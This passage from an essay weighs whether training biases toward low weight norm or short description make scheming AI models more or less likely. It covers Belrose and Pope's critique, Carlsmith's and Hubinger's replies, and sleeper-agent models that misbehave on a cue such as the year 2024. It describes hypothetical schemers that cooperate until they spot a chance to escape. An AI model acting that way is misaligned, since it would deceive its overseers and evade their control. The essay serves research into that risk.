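Nora Belrose and Pope developed the criticism in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). They argue that if "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives likely models short codes, it is only another word for "likely". If it means something else, the question is what training favours, and they think this counts against schemers. Deep networks, they say, behave like ensembles of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. Networks also favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply at subtle signs that it could escape. They put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

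The norm results only partly support the point about sharp changes. Two-layer networks need large weights to treat nearly identical inputs differently, but deeper networks can do so with much smaller weights. To multiply a difference by 200, a chain of two weights needs a sum of squares of 400, while a chain of eight needs about 30. A schemer that cooperates until it sees an opportunity may also switch only once, which would make its behaviour more like majority than parity.

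Belrose and Pope also offer a parody of the simplicity argument. A network that memorises its training data can compute something very simple, such as a constant, on all new inputs. By the same reasoning, training should prefer it to a network that generalises, but in practice networks do generalise. Carlsmith answered that fitting the data and then switching to a constant doesn't seem simple to him. He also found it odd that a preference for simplicity would predict memorising, since people use that preference to explain generalisation. The ungrokking experiments of Varma and colleagues showed that the parody's prediction is sometimes right under weight decay, when the dataset is small.

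In the comments on the essay, Hubinger used program length to argue that the essay's way of counting functions was inconsistent. Belrose denied that program length is a proper formalism for neural networks. Training, she wrote, searches over the parameters of a circuit with a fixed structure, size and running time, so theories about programs or circuits of varying length don't apply. In another discussion, she said she would be shocked if networks' preference for simple functions had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity. Hubinger replied that he had used program length because it is easy to reason about. He said that it captures some facts about how networks generalise but gets others badly wrong, and that the theory is easy to restrict to algorithms of a fixed size.

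Belrose is right that a fixed running time matters. Musat's theorem equates small norms with short programs only for looped, fixed-precision transformers at the global optimum. In networks without loops, small norms correspond to more restricted kinds of description. But she dismisses circuit size too strongly, given Jacot's theorem about deep residual networks.

Musat's theorem is also too imprecise to resolve an advantage as small as the one Carlsmith estimated. For a function whose shortest program has 8 trillion bits, the size of a trillion 8-bit weights, the formula gives about 187 billion non-zero weights, and 50 extra bits add about one more. But the formula is only accurate in the limit, so it doesn't determine which of two models has the smaller norm when their programs differ in length by 50 bits.

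### Does training select for low norm instead?

The earlier essay *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) criticises the related claim that training favours models that search through many options for the one that best meets a simple goal. Search makes programs short but slow. For example, bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order, is probably the shortest sorting program, but it is extremely slow. A network has a fixed amount of computation per pass, so any computation it uses for search is unavailable for a better direct policy.

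In the comments, the essay's author argued that gradient descent finds functions with a low norm, not a short description. Vladimir Nesov replied that simple behaviours take up more of the space of possible weights, so training from a random start is more likely to reach one. The author gave the counterexample of a model made of a single square matrix. Almost all random matrices are invertible, and in general an invertible matrix has no description shorter than its list of entries, so random starting points create almost no pressure towards short descriptions.

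The counterexample is about how common different matrices are, though, and weight decay orders them differently. If a network builds the matrix as a product of three or more trained matrices, the penalty favours low-rank matrices, which are extremely rare among random ones but have short descriptions. Low norm and short description then go together. When someone made the same claim about low norm in another thread, a commenter replied that the two statements might be roughly equivalent. Musat later proved a precise version of this for his class of networks.

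It is also unclear how strongly training selects for low norm. *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) cites strong theoretical and empirical evidence against the idea that gradient descent minimises a norm by itself. An explicit penalty does reduce norms, but in networks with normalisation layers, much of that reduction leaves the function unchanged. Large language models have such layers, so small weights would be weak evidence that they prefer simple goals.

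### The missing measurement

Carlsmith responded to Belrose and Pope that if training's actual biases count against schemers, this is worth arguing for directly, since such evidence could outweigh an argument from ignorance. That evidence doesn't exist yet for the weight norm, and no one in this debate has measured the norms of a scheming model and a non-scheming one.

The relevant comparison is between the smallest weight norm at which an architecture can reach a given training loss with scheming and the smallest at which it can reach the same loss without scheming. No known method finds these two norms for a large language model. Comparing the norms of two trained models wouldn't be enough, because those also depend on the models' starting weights, their optimiser settings and how long they trained.

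Researchers can build stand-ins for schemers. Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", language models that misbehave when a cue such as the year 2024 appears in the prompt. Belrose objected that a schemer would act on a goal across many situations, not on a single cue. Even in a more realistic stand-in, researchers would have put the hidden behaviour there on purpose. They could use the model's weight norm to measure how much weight it takes to add that behaviour to a given model, but not to tell whether training would have produced it without their intervention.
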